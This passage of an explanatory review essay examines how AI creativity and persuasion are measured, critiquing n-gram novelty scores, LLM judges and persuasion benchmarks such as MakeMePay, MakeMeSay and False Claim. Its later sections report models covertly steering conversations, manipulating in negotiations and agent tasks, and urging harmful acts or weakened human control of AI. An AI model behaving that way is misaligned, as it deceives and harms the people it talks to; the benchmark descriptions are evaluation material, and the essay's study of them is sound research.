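| Unconventional / conventional solutions | 0.76 / 0.75 | 13.98 / 14.11 | 3.02 / 2.60 |
| Accepted / rejected papers | 0.71 / 0.71 | 8.62 / 8.50 | 2.84 / 2.85 |

Perplexity did not help distinguish the more creative texts from the less creative ones. In two of the three tasks it was slightly higher for the less creative texts, and the differences were tiny compared with the spread within each group.

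The Creativity Index worked only for plots, perhaps because it seems to measure unusual phrasing, which doesn't always accompany an unusual idea. The researchers had rephrased all the solutions to the household problems in a consistent style before scoring them, and the index could then barely distinguish using a tool in a strange way from using it normally. The LLM judge still gave the unconventional solutions higher scores, so it was presumably responding to something besides style.

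Even for plots, the index depends heavily on its settings. Against one corpus, human plots scored 0.65 and model plots 0.47 when the researchers counted only five-word phrases. When they averaged over phrase lengths from five to eleven words, the scores were 0.92 and 0.87. The researchers also left out well-known films, which probably raised the human score because people have retold those plots all over the web.

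The labels are debatable too. Lu and colleagues labeled every human plot creative and every model plot uncreative, which assumes part of what a test of creativity is meant to determine. When they showed graduate students pairs of texts from each task, the students agreed with the labels 73% of the time. That is well above chance, but even a perfect measure of what these students considered creative would often have failed to match the labels.

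### What professional writers thought of unusual phrases

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared n-gram novelty with the opinions of 26 professional writers. The researchers took 50 passages of about 400 words from *New Yorker* fiction, then had two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, write 50 passages from summaries of the same stories. Because these models' training data is public, the researchers could check whether a phrase had occurred in it.

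Three writers read each passage closely and judged whether each highlighted phrase made sense by itself, made sense in context, and was novel. A phrase counted as creative for a writer who said yes to all three. The study and a smaller follow-up on newer models collected 8,618 of these ratings.

To score the phrases automatically, the researchers calculated a form of perplexity from word counts. For each word, they searched the training data for the longest stretch of preceding words that occurred there:

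P(word | context) = times the context and word occur together / times the context occurs

Unusual phrases were more likely to seem creative, and a rise of one standard deviation in logged perplexity roughly doubled the odds. But about 91% of the ratings of highly novel phrases were "not creative". In one phrase, a character "stitched the frayed edges of cloaks and ragged seams of fear", which is unlikely to occur anywhere else but doesn't make much sense. A quarter of the phrases that writers found creative had below-average perplexity. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here". The words are plain, but a writer admired the line for showing a narrator's emotional distance.

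The 91% figure sounds more damning than it is. Creative phrases were rare in general, and writers marked only about 7% of all phrases as novel. If 9% of the ratings in the highly novel group were "creative", that group did somewhat better than average. The group is also less extreme than its label, "top-quartile", suggests, since it contains half of the distinct phrases that the writers rated. (The researchers favoured phrases with many novel n-grams when deciding what to highlight, which may be why.)

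A bigger problem is that the writers rarely agreed about which phrases were creative. An average of 2.8 writers rated each highly novel phrase, and at least one of them found it creative in 21% of cases. Individual writers called these phrases creative in 9% of their ratings, so the figure would have been 9% if they had agreed perfectly. If each writer had picked 9% of the phrases at random, it would have been about 23% (1 − 0.91²·⁸), which is much closer to the actual result.

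Saakyan and colleagues report good agreement on novelty, with an average of 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect. However, their statistic counts it as full agreement when two writers both leave a phrase unmarked, and the writers left most phrases unmarked. By my calculation, using the same formula, two writers who each marked 7% of phrases at random would score about 0.74. N-gram novelty is still a poor guide to creativity, but no score could have predicted one writer's marks very well, because even the other writers' marks didn't.

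In the study's human stories, unusual phrases made sense in context as often as ordinary ones. In the models' stories, each standard deviation of extra perplexity reduced the odds that a phrase fitted its context, by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for the newer OLMo-2. Published authors usually choose a strange phrase for a reason, but a strange phrase from these models was more likely to be a mistake. Rewarding a model for n-gram novelty could easily produce more of these mistakes.

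The odds of a phrase seeming creative were about half as high for the newer models GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for the human writers, much like the odds for the OLMo models. But each of the two newer models wrote only five passages, and they were compared with stories that the *New Yorker* accepted, a standard that most people's fiction would probably not meet either.

### Distance in meaning

Counting phrases also fails in the opposite way, because a model that paraphrases a training document gets a high novelty score even though it says nothing new. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, tried to fix this by searching for similar meanings. They studied SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data, and split all of that data into overlapping chunks of 512 tokens. For each output, a fast search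 found the 100 nearest chunks, and a slower program then compared them with the output in detail.

The raw similarities were hard to interpret, since even human text that was certainly not in the training data looked somewhat similar to it. The researchers therefore divided each score by a human baseline:

calibrated similarity = similarity to the training data / median similarity for comparable human text

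An output that scores 1 is about as close to the training data as human writing, and lower scores mean more novelty.

By this measure, finished assistants were more novel than the base models they came from. This is consistent with the evidence that model output is conventional, because an answer can be far from everything in the training data and still be the same every time. When asked how many people were in its family, the assistant version of SmolLM2 replied that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. The reply scored 0.52, about half the similarity of a typical human answer. Chatbot users have seen that reply many times, but it scored as novel because the model had learned it in later training and the search covered only the earlier data.

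Davydov and colleagues acknowledge that nonsense is "trivially" novel by their definition, so they kept only correct answers where they could check them. For open-ended text, they read 50 outputs from each of four models, removed the incoherent ones (up to 16%), and found the same overall pattern. The filter for correct answers was not very strict, though. The reference answer to what happens if you swallow gum is that it passes through your digestive system. The base model's answer, that swallowing gum isn't harmful, had a calibrated similarity of 4.88. The assistant's answer, that gum can cause a blockage and is best avoided, had a calibrated similarity of 0.51. Both passed as correct, although the assistant's more novel answer gives nearly the opposite impression from the reference.

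The researchers also checked their measure against human intuition. One person read 149 pairs of correct answers, one from the base model and one from the assistant, without knowing which was which, and chose the more novel or creative answer in each pair. These choices agreed with the measure 83% of the time. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because in the published examples of this task the base model answers in about five words and the assistant in several times as many. Someone who always chose the fuller answer might have agreed just as often.

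Lu and colleagues tried to measure ideas more directly by having a model extract five core concepts from each text, then measuring how far apart those concepts were. On a small sample, unconventional and conventional solutions to household problems both scored 0.402.

### How detail raises a judge's score

Psychologists often test originality with the Alternative Uses Task, in which people think of unusual uses for an everyday object. One automatic score is the semantic distance between the object and the answer. For a shovel, for example, "fling tennis balls for a dog to chase" scores 0.63. A random dictionary word might well score higher, which may partly explain why these distances match human ratings of individual answers only loosely.

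Researchers have therefore turned to language models that can read the whole answer. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them on 4,813 uses for a shoe or a fork, all in Italian. ChatGPT-4o wrote 3,548 of the answers, and 81 psychology students wrote the rest. Two of the scorers, OCSAI and CLAUS, were trained on answers that people had already rated. ChatGPT-4o was also the third scorer, and it received the same instructions as the human raters.

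The researchers scored each answer twice, first in full and then reduced to its core idea. For example, in an earlier study by Arora and colleagues, a model suggested making a "Portable Zen Garden" by filling a shoe with sand and adding pebbles and a rake of toothpicks, and the researchers kept only the name. The table shows average scores on a scale of 1 to 5, with the students split into a more original half and a less original half.

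| Scorer | Version | ChatGPT-4o | Less original students | More original students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Full | 1.99 | 1.96 | 2.11 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Full | 3.49 | 2.37 | 3.07 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Core idea | 2.06 | 2.04 | 2.78 |
| OCSAI | Full | 2.87 | 2.62 | 2.70 |
| OCSAI | Core idea | 2.77 | 2.46 | 2.80 |
| CLAUS | Full | 3.31 | 2.96 | 3.09 |
| CLAUS | Core idea | 3.02 | 2.95 | 3.10 |

ChatGPT-4o scored its own full answers well above the students'. Removing the extra detail lowered the scores of its answers by 1.43 points and the students' by about 0.3, which eliminated its lead. Much of its apparent favouritism towards its own ideas was therefore a preference for detailed ones.

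Domanti and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the bias towards machine answers disappears in all three scorers. The conclusion relies on comparing ChatGPT-4o with only the better half of the students, and they formed the halves from each scorer's own ratings, which more or less guarantees that the top half gets high ratings from that scorer. If we average the two halves, OCSAI still rates ChatGPT-4o's core ideas slightly higher (2.77 against about 2.63), and CLAUS rates the two equally. Only ChatGPT-4o, the third scorer, clearly changes which group it rates higher. This also explains an apparent conflict with Arora and colleagues, who didn't divide their human group and found that OCSAI still rated machine answers higher after the same kind of cut.

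Shortening the answers may also remove more than presentation. A shoe full of sand with a toothpick rake is a workable plan, and a reader may be right to score it higher than the bare name "Portable Zen Garden". We can't tell how much the detail influenced the human raters, because they never scored the shortened answers. They gave 94% of the full answers exactly 2 out of 5, so the human ranking in the table depends on a small number of exceptions.

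Using a test designed for people creates its own problems. The students had three minutes per object to say their answers aloud and produced an average of 15.6 ideas over the two objects, while ChatGPT-4o produced 43.8. Psychologists count ideas because people run out of them, but Lu and colleagues point out that the count means less for a model, which can generate text endlessly. The task also dates from the 1960s, so a model has probably read many lists of odd uses for a shoe, and a good score may partly reflect memory. People will also remember some of their answers, but they have read much less than a model has.

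### The same judge, asked again

A fair judge should at least evaluate the same text the same way each time, but Lu and colleagues report that the same judge was consistent across three runs only 40% of the time. How bad this is depends on the scale. For a yes-or-no question, 40% would be poor, since three random answers all match 25% of the time. On a five-point scale, 40% would be mediocre but well above chance, since three random choices all match only 4% of the time.

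The wording of the question also affects the verdicts. When Lu and colleagues asked whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional", about 20% of the verdicts contradicted each other. On the conference papers, the judges' scores for a paper's contribution correlated at most 0.23 with the human reviewers' scores.

These judges were models from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones have similar problems. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on research ideas. They collected 154 papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference with excellent ratings, whose originality several reviewers had praised and none had disputed. They paired each with a less novel idea on a similar topic. In one set of pairs, the less novel idea came from a rejected paper that reviewers had called unoriginal. In the other, Claude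 Sonnet 4.5 wrote the idea in a single attempt, and the researchers assumed it was less novel.

They then varied the instructions. One version told the judge that conference reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another didn't mention reviewers and asked only which idea was novel. On the pairs with a machine-written idea, GPT-5.4 was right 93.5% of the time with the first version and 40.9% with the second. It gave different verdicts on more than half of the pairs, and at least one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs must have been wrong, whatever the true answers were.

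Mentioning reviewers may have helped partly by prompting the judges to look for the text that seemed more like a real conference paper, which is easier than deciding which idea is new. If ties count as half right, the version that mentioned reviewers beat the version that didn't by 6 to 49 points, depending on the judge, on pairs with a machine-written idea, but by only 1 to 11 points when people wrote both ideas. If the sentence had simply made the judges better at assessing novelty, we would expect similar improvements on both kinds of pair.

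To find out whether style was responsible, the researchers rewrote all the ideas as short plans with a purpose and a method. The gap between the two versions of the question grew, from about 53 to 68 points for GPT-5.4. A common format helps keep style out of a comparison, but it evidently doesn't make a judge reliable.

This instability can change a study's overall result. Sternlicht and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare ideas from a stronger and a weaker Claude model. It chose the stronger model's idea in 38.3% of pairs under one set of instructions and 66.9% under another. A developer could honestly get either figure, and would probably publish only one.

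Language-model judges do have some value, however. Saakyan and colleagues gave GPT-5 some examples and asked it to find the phrases that their writers had considered novel. It scored 41 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed phrases and false alarms, compared with about 10 for random selection. It was much worse at finding phrases that didn't fit their context, scoring 14. This weakness is worrying in a judge of novelty, because the formulas can't detect when a strange phrase makes no sense, so the judge has to.

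When experts compared two literary imitations, GPT-5's count of novel phrases also helped to predict which one they would prefer. Saakyan and colleagues call it a better predictor than the Creativity Index, but the two fitted the data almost equally well.

### Letting a judge look up earlier work

An idea is new only in relation to earlier work, so it seems sensible to let a judge search the literature. When Sternlicht and colleagues gave their judges the abstracts of five related papers for each idea, some judges improved by up to 16 points, others stayed about the same and a few got worse.

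To see how the abstracts could do harm, the researchers looked at ten cases that GPT-5.4 had judged correctly without them and incorrectly with them. Five were novel ideas that it rated as not novel once it had the abstracts. Typically, one paper covered half of the idea and another covered the rest, and GPT-5.4 labeled the combination obvious even though human reviewers had praised it. Almost any idea would fail such a test, since most new ideas combine old ones.

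The other five were unoriginal ideas that the judge now labelled novel. It had identified each as a familiar mixture of known methods when it didn't have the abstracts. Given the abstracts, it compared each idea with the five papers and labelled it novel because none of them covered it completely. The instructions were to assess novelty relative to the papers provided, which probably encouraged the mistake.

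A search that finds no earlier version of an idea is weaker evidence of novelty than it seems. Suppose that half of all ideas are old and that a search finds the earlier version of an old idea 60% of the time. Out of 100 ideas, the search will find nothing for the 50 new ones and for 20 of the old ones, so 20 of the 70 ideas that seem new will be old. A judge that relies only on the search, and not on its own knowledge, will mistake an old idea for a new one every time the search misses the earlier version.

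The ten cases can't show how often any of this happens, because the researchers picked five of each kind from cases that had gone wrong. GPT-5.4's overall score on this task rose by about two points when it had the abstracts, so the abstracts must have corrected some mistakes as well as causing others.

A more thorough search didn't solve the problem. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could search any number of papers, but it scored 11 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts and cost ten times as much. Because the models differ, the comparison doesn't show that the extra searching caused the lower score. Two systems that other researchers built to check novelty also did worse than a plain request to the same model.

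### Controls that help

The easiest improvement is to control for length, preferably by setting a limit before anyone writes. If every person and every model has 30 words to describe a use for a shoe, each can choose which details to include. If the experimenter shortens finished answers instead, part of the idea may be lost. Giving everyone the same amount of time would also matter, at least for people.

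Rewriting every idea in a common style prevents a formula from rewarding unusual phrases, as the household problems showed. But a careless rewriter could make a dull idea clearer or drop the clever part of a good one. Sternlicht and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 for the rewriting, and it was also one of their judges. It would be safer to use a person or model with no other role in the test, and to ask the original author whether the new version is accurate.

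Expert raters are still necessary, because someone has to decide whether a strange idea makes sense. The disagreement among Saakyan and colleagues' writers suggests that three per text is too few. A standard formula shows how the reliability of an average score depends on the number of raters, k, and the correlation between any two of them, r:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the correlation between raters (r) is only 0.1, the average of three ratings has a reliability of 0.25, and reaching 0.7 takes about 20 raters. Hiring 20 professional writers for every passage would be very expensive. Experts may agree more on technical ideas than on fiction, where people with good taste can reasonably like different things.

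Experts can also look for earlier work, and it misleads them less easily than it misled the judges. Sternlicht and colleagues had a computer science professor compare 30 of their pairs, most of which Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong. The professor didn't know which ideas came from a model but preferred the human idea every time, often naming an earlier paper that had made the machine's idea familiar. One professor's opinion isn't proof, and human and machine abstracts may be easy to tell apart, but other people can check a named paper in a way they can't check a bare score. Verdicts would be more useful if judges had to cite such a paper, and if "no earlier work found" counted as uncertain rather than new.

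The best control, where possible, is to test the idea itself. If someone proposes opening a tin by rubbing its lid against concrete, we can try it, and the result won't depend on how well they described it. Similarly, clumsy prose doesn't make a correct proof wrong. We can test a research idea by running the experiment and asking reviewers to judge the results, ideally without telling them who had the idea. This takes far longer than reading a proposal, but it exposes ideas that sounded promising only because no one had worked out the details.

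A test of this kind measures value, not novelty, so researchers also need to search for earlier work. It is hard to see how such a test would apply to a metaphor, a myth or a new interpretation of history. Nobody can test whether "we are the silence in which the universe hears itself" works. For ideas like that, researchers have little choice but to rely on readers who know enough to recognise an old thought in new words.

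## Whether persuasion tests measure one ability

Persuasion seems easier to test than originality because researchers can count changed opinions or donations. But different tests count different things, and developers often report the results side by side as if they all measured the same ability. That only makes sense if the tests have construct validity, meaning that each measures the trait it was designed to measure. If persuasiveness is a single ability, a model that does well on one sound test should usually do well on the others.

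Many of these tests are automated, with a program or another language model taking the place of the listener, the judge or both.

### How the automated tests work

The simplest tests don't involve a listener. In one that Dementaviciute and colleagues call Rewrite Text, a model rewrites a human-written passage to make it more persuasive. A small program then scores the new version against the original. The program learned from pairs of texts that people had compared, so a high score means that the rewrite resembles writing people have called persuasive, not that it changed anyone's opinion.

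Other tests use a simulated persuadee. In Subjective Opinion, the persuadee rates its support for a social or political claim from 1 to 5, has a seven-message conversation with the model, and rates the claim again. The score is the change divided by the largest change possible in that direction. A persuadee that moves from 2 to 4 has moved two of a possible three points, for a score of 0.67, while one that moves from 4 to 5 has moved the only point possible, for a score of 1. A model can therefore score higher by strengthening a supporter's view than by converting an opponent.

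In False Claim, which is about facts, the model receives a question and a wrong answer, and writes a paragraph of misleading evidence for that answer. The persuadee reads the paragraph and answers the question. The model succeeds if the reply contains the wrong answer.

MakeMePay is one of two games that OpenAI has used. The model plays a con artist, and its target has an imaginary $100. The conversation lasts up to ten turns and ends at the first donation. The score is the average amount the model obtains.

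In MakeMeSay, the model has to get the persuadee to say a secret codeword without noticing. If the codeword is "candle", the model might bring up power cuts until the persuadee says it. The model loses if it uses the word first. After 15 rounds, the persuadee has to guess the codeword, and the model wins only if the guess is wrong. The model can win without changing any of the persuadee's beliefs, so the game mostly tests covert steering of a conversation.

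An LLM judge can also decide the score. In a test called Rationale, a model explains why one debate argument is better than another, and the judge compares the explanation with one that GPT-4 wrote earlier. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. In Benign Request, the model tries to talk a reluctant persuadee into something harmless, and the judge rates the model's effectiveness from 1 to 5. The persuadee's decision doesn't count towards the score, so a model can score well even if the persuadee refuses.

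Language models that judge persuasiveness have trouble with fine distinctions. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) told models how persuasive to be on a 100-point scale, then asked an evaluator model to identify the level from the text. The evaluator was fairly good at separating attempts to persuade from other messages, but it identified the exact level only about 2% of the time at best and kept choosing certain numbers, such as 85.

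### How far the tests agree

These scores are in different units (dollars, wins, points on a scale), so researchers compare the order in which each test ranks the models. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orders are:

ρ = 1 − (6 × Σ dᵢ²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and dᵢ is the difference between the i-th model's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

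Suppose two tests rank five models identically, so ρ is 1. The developer of the best model, A, then trains it to refuse the task in the second test. That test scores each refusal as zero, so A falls to last place on it.

| Model | Rank on test 1 | Rank on test 2 | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 20)/(5 × 24) = 0. The correlation has dropped from 1 to 0, although none of the models has become better or worse at persuading. With fifteen models, the same refusal would lower ρ only to about 0.63.

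Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published tests on fifteen models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Seven of the tests are described above. In one of the other two, the model tries to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat, and in the other it defends a wrong answer in a debate among three agents. GPT-4.1 mini played every listener and GPT-4o did all the judging, so a change of listener or judge can't explain why the tests disagree.

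The tests agreed only weakly. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The average correlation between pairs of tests was 0.25, excluding the debate test, which gave rather different rankings when the researchers repeated part of it. They attribute much of this inconsistency to their limit on the length of each message.

Noisy tests would also produce low correlations, even if they measured the same ability. To check for this, the researchers split each test's items into two halves and compared the rankings from the two. The remaining eight tests had reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99, where 1 means no noise. A standard formula then estimates how closely two noise-free tests would agree:

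corrected correlation = ρ / √(rₐ × r_b)

Here rₐ and r_b are the reliabilities of the two tests. If both are 0.9, a measured correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.28. Across the eight tests, the correction raised the average correlation to only 0.29, while researchers commonly look for about 0.7 between two measures of the same trait. The choice of models affects the average more than measurement noise does. Allowing for that choice, the estimated range for the average is 0.00 to 0.50, all of it well below 0.7.

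Most of the agreement between tests was about weak models. Nearly every test placed the smallest models near the bottom. The average correlation between tests was 0.35 among the ten models the researchers ran on their own machines, and 0.00 among the five frontier models, which they reached through the developers' services.

That zero correlation is less certain than its published interval of −0.16 to 0.19 suggests, because the interval accounts for the choice of test items but not the choice of models, and there were only five models. The worked example shows that one model's refusals can eliminate a perfect correlation in a group this small, and Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every game of MakeMePay. Some of the disagreement between tests about frontier models is therefore probably due to which tasks the models refuse.

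### Ability and willingness

To see how much refused and empty attempts affect a model's rank, Dementaviciute and colleagues left them out instead of scoring them as zero. The average correlation between the tests rose from 0.25 to 0.34, so these attempts account for some of the disagreement, but a good deal remains without them.

This comparison counts only open refusals, but a model can also decline by doing a different task from the one it was given. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused the False Claim task outright, yet in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the falsehood instead of supporting it. Claude Fable 5.1 declined either way 84% of the time, compared with 12% for EXAONE 4.0.1 32B, a mid-sized model from LG. Models that declined more often tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.81), so the ranking on this test mostly reflected compliance.

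When the researchers counted only the paragraphs that argued for the falsehood, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63%, and the test's average correlation with the others rose from −0.26 to 0.38. The 91% may overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. If it was more willing to argue for the more plausible falsehoods, its claims were easier to argue for than those of a model that argued for all of them.

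The tests also differ in how strongly their results correlate with general capability. The researchers measured capability by averaging each model's results on two tests, one of knowledge and reasoning and one of following instructions. The table shows how each persuasion test's ranking correlated with the average ranking on the other eight persuasion tests, and with capability.

| Test | Type of persuasion | Correlation with the other tests | Correlation with capability |
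|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Rational | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Rational | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Rational | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Rational | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Rational | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| MakeMeSay | Manipulation | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| MakeMePay | Manipulation | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Manipulation | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The five tests of rational persuasion agreed moderately with one another, averaging 0.56. The three manipulation tests showed almost no agreement with each other (0.03) or with the rational persuasion tests (0.06). Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two models on four of the five rational persuasion tests and in the bottom two on all three manipulation tests.

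There is only thin evidence that rational persuasion is one ability and manipulation is several. Dementaviciute and colleagues tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests, and after they corrected for this, the p-value for this split was 0.39, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Excluding refusals removed about two-thirds of the gap between the two kinds of test, and so did removing the effect of capability. A simpler explanation is that more capable models do well at most persuasion tasks but decline many of the dishonest ones, and that different models decline different ones.

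Even the agreement among the rational tests may reflect something other than persuasive ability. Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat had a correlation of 0.56, which fell to −0.01 after the researchers controlled for capability. Models could be scoring well on both tests because they stay on topic and follow instructions. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite an experiment with human participants in which larger models mostly lost their persuasive advantage after an adjustment for such basic competence. Some correlation with capability isn't a flaw in a test, since an incoherent message is unlikely to persuade anyone. But a persuasion test adds little to a general exam if both rank models almost identically, as was nearly the case with Subjective Opinion.

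The study's main weakness is that its listener, GPT-4.1 mini, may respond to arguments quite differently from a person. Its responses also depend heavily on its instructions. In Benign Request, it agreed to almost everything until the researchers told it to resist. In the meat test, they gave it two personalities, one hard to persuade and one easy, and the two resulting rankings had a correlation of −0.30, so models that were better at persuading one personality tended to be somewhat worse at persuading the other. The researchers tried a different listener on two tests and got broadly similar rankings, but that listener was also a language model. They also adapted all nine tests to a common setup, and the original versions might agree with each other more or less than the adapted ones did.

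### A test of willingness

Researchers can also test a model's willingness to persuade by itself. Kowal and colleagues, a group led by the research organisation FAR.AI, built the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether anybody changes their mind. They define an attempt as any content with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. They argue that a failed attempt to recruit a simulated user to a terrorist group is still alarming, because the same message could work on a more vulnerable reader.

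The test covers 600 statements, with 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial opinions, conspiracy theories, statements that would weaken human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts such as kidnapping. The researchers tell a model to persuade a user of the statement. GPT-4o plays the user, who always begins strongly opposed, with a belief of 20 or less out of 100. After each of the model's messages, an evaluator decides whether it was an attempt to persuade, and a separate program identifies refusals. Some messages are neither, such as when Qwen3 32B responded to a harmful topic by discussing how the police investigate such crimes.

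Three researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, and the evaluator matched their majority verdict 84% of the time. Using other evaluators changed the results by several points but never reversed them. This test seems more reliable than the ones that score success, since it only has to establish what a message is meant to do, not how a simulated mind responded to it.

Every model tried to persuade on all the harmless topics. On the harmful ones, GPT-4o tried on 59 of the 100 statements, and Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on around 30. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B refused nearly all of them. When the researchers reworded the harmful topics as requests for help with the act itself, GPT-4o refused every one. Its training had apparently taught it to refuse requests for help committing a crime, but not requests to urge someone else to commit one.

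Those results went out of date quickly. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025), a post by the same group, reports that Google began work on the problem when it learned of the findings, and that a newer version of Gemini 2.5 was at least 50 percentage points less willing to persuade on extreme topics. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, also from FAR.AI, describes large reductions in willingness for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. But *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February 2026, newer GPT and Claude models complied with almost no extreme requests, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly any request to persuade. Google's improvement evidently hadn't carried over to its next model. Because a developer can raise or lower a model's willingness within months, a result for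 one version doesn't reliably predict the result for the next.

The Attempt to Persuade Eval measures whether a model obeys an instruction to persuade. It doesn't measure whether the model would manipulate someone without being told to. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) came closer to measuring that in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*. They put six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings, from negotiations to office-style tasks for agents, and counted how often each model manipulated. They varied the incentives, the difficulty of the task, and whether the instructions demanded honesty or permitted manipulation.

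The average rank correlation between settings was 0.055, so which model manipulated most in one setting barely predicted which would do so in another. The causes of manipulation also differed. Instructions and binding incentives mattered most where a model could gain by misrepresenting what it would do later, while task difficulty mattered most where it could gain by misreporting a fact. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, but there seems to be no single willingness to manipulate, just as there is no single ability.

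### Winning the vote and winning the debate

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) scored the same debates in two ways and got two different rankings. Its platform, PERSUASIO, runs debates according to a formal theory that the argumentation theorist Henry Prakken set out in 2006. Every sentence counts as one of six moves: making a claim, asking why, giving reasons, asking a neutral question, conceding a point or retracting one. The platform keeps a list of each speaker's commitments, adding claims as they appear and deleting any that the speaker withdraws.

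A debater wins if the opponent accepts the debater's opening claim or retracts their own. For example, suppose the first debater opens by claiming that the state should fund more private operations, and the second opens by denying it. If the second later writes "I accept that it should", the first wins. A debate is a draw if nobody has won after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes when a person is taking part.

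The researchers ran 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The 22 participants were 13 computer science students and nine systems built from GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Each model competed on its own, as a team of agents that drafted sentences and picked the most persuasive, and as a similar team that could also look up earlier political arguments. Separately, 3,234 people read pairs of four-turn excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker, making 9,702 judgements.

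To turn wins and votes into rankings, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each participant a strength θ such that:

P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

Two participants of equal strength each have a 50% chance. If one is stronger by 1, its chance rises to about 73%.

The nine systems took the top nine places in the crowd's ranking. In the formal ranking, a student who had come only 15th with the crowd placed first, and the crowd's top two systems dropped to 13th and 14th.

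Robinson and colleagues attribute the models' popularity to fluent, well-organised and confident writing, which is plausible. The format also helped, because a reader who sees four turns from the middle of a debate can't tell who will give in at the end. Looking up earlier arguments improved the impression a system made but didn't make it harder to beat. For all three models, the version with that ability did best of the three versions with the crowd, but not in the formal ranking.

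The paper makes the contrast sound starker than it was, however. It describes the models as falling sharply under formal rules while humans show the opposite pattern. These are the average places in the two published rankings, where 1 is best:

| Participants | Crowd's vote | Formal result |
|---|---|---|
| Nine model-based systems | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Thirteen students | 16.0 | 13.9 |

The systems still did better than the students on average, and students took all of the bottom eight places in the formal ranking. Applying Spearman's formula to the two rankings gives about 0.40, which is higher than the average agreement among the automated tests. The formal ranking is also uncertain. Three-quarters of the debates were between models, and the 13 students made only 60 debate appearances, fewer than five each, so one concession could move a student a long way up or down.

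A deeper objection is that a debater can win under the formal rules without persuading anyone. The researchers assigned each debater a side, so a student who typed "I accept" may have just been tired of defending a position they never held. Someone can also change their mind and never admit it. The rules don't require a reason to be true or to support the claim, so a debater who ignores every good argument will never lose. The models also judged whether they themselves had conceded, as Robinson and colleagues acknowledge, and an agreeable model could lose by being polite. The result therefore seems closer to a measure of who holds out longest than of "logical persuasiveness".

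The crowd's vote has a similar gap, since nobody asked the readers whether their own views on healthcare or immigration had changed. The study shows that a model that argues impressively may not be hard to beat in a structured debate, which is useful to know for anyone planning to use one in legal argument. But neither ranking measures belief change, as the experiments on human participants did.

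### An attempt at a theoretical footing

With so many competing measures, a theory of what a good persuader should do would help. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) takes one from economics, Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. In this theory, a sender chooses what information to reveal, and a rational receiver, who knows how the sender chooses, updates their beliefs and acts.

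Suppose an investor looks at 100 business plans, of which 20 will work, and backs any plan with at least an even chance of working. The investor would back none of them without more information, and only the 20 good ones with full information. A promoter who wants as many plans backed as possible can commit to a check that passes all 20 good plans and 20 of the 80 bad ones. A plan that passes has exactly an even chance of working, so the investor backs all 40. That is twice as many as with full information, and the promoter hasn't lied, because the investor knows how lenient the check is.

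The measure of success is the persuasion gain, which is the sender's payoff at the receiver's new belief (μ) minus the payoff at the old one (μ₀):

gain = v(μ) − v(μ₀)

Cheng and You's benchmark scores the persuader by the receiver's position on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. With Llama 3.1 8B as the receiver, DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 in three, while GPT-4o gained 0.06 and 0.62.

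The choice of listener could matter more than the choice of persuader. In a single round, DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.48 points against Mistral 7B, more than six times its gain against Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.2 3B, a weaker persuader, gained nothing against Llama 3.1 8B but gained 1.21 points against Mistral, far more than DeepSeek-R1 gained against Llama 3.1 8B.

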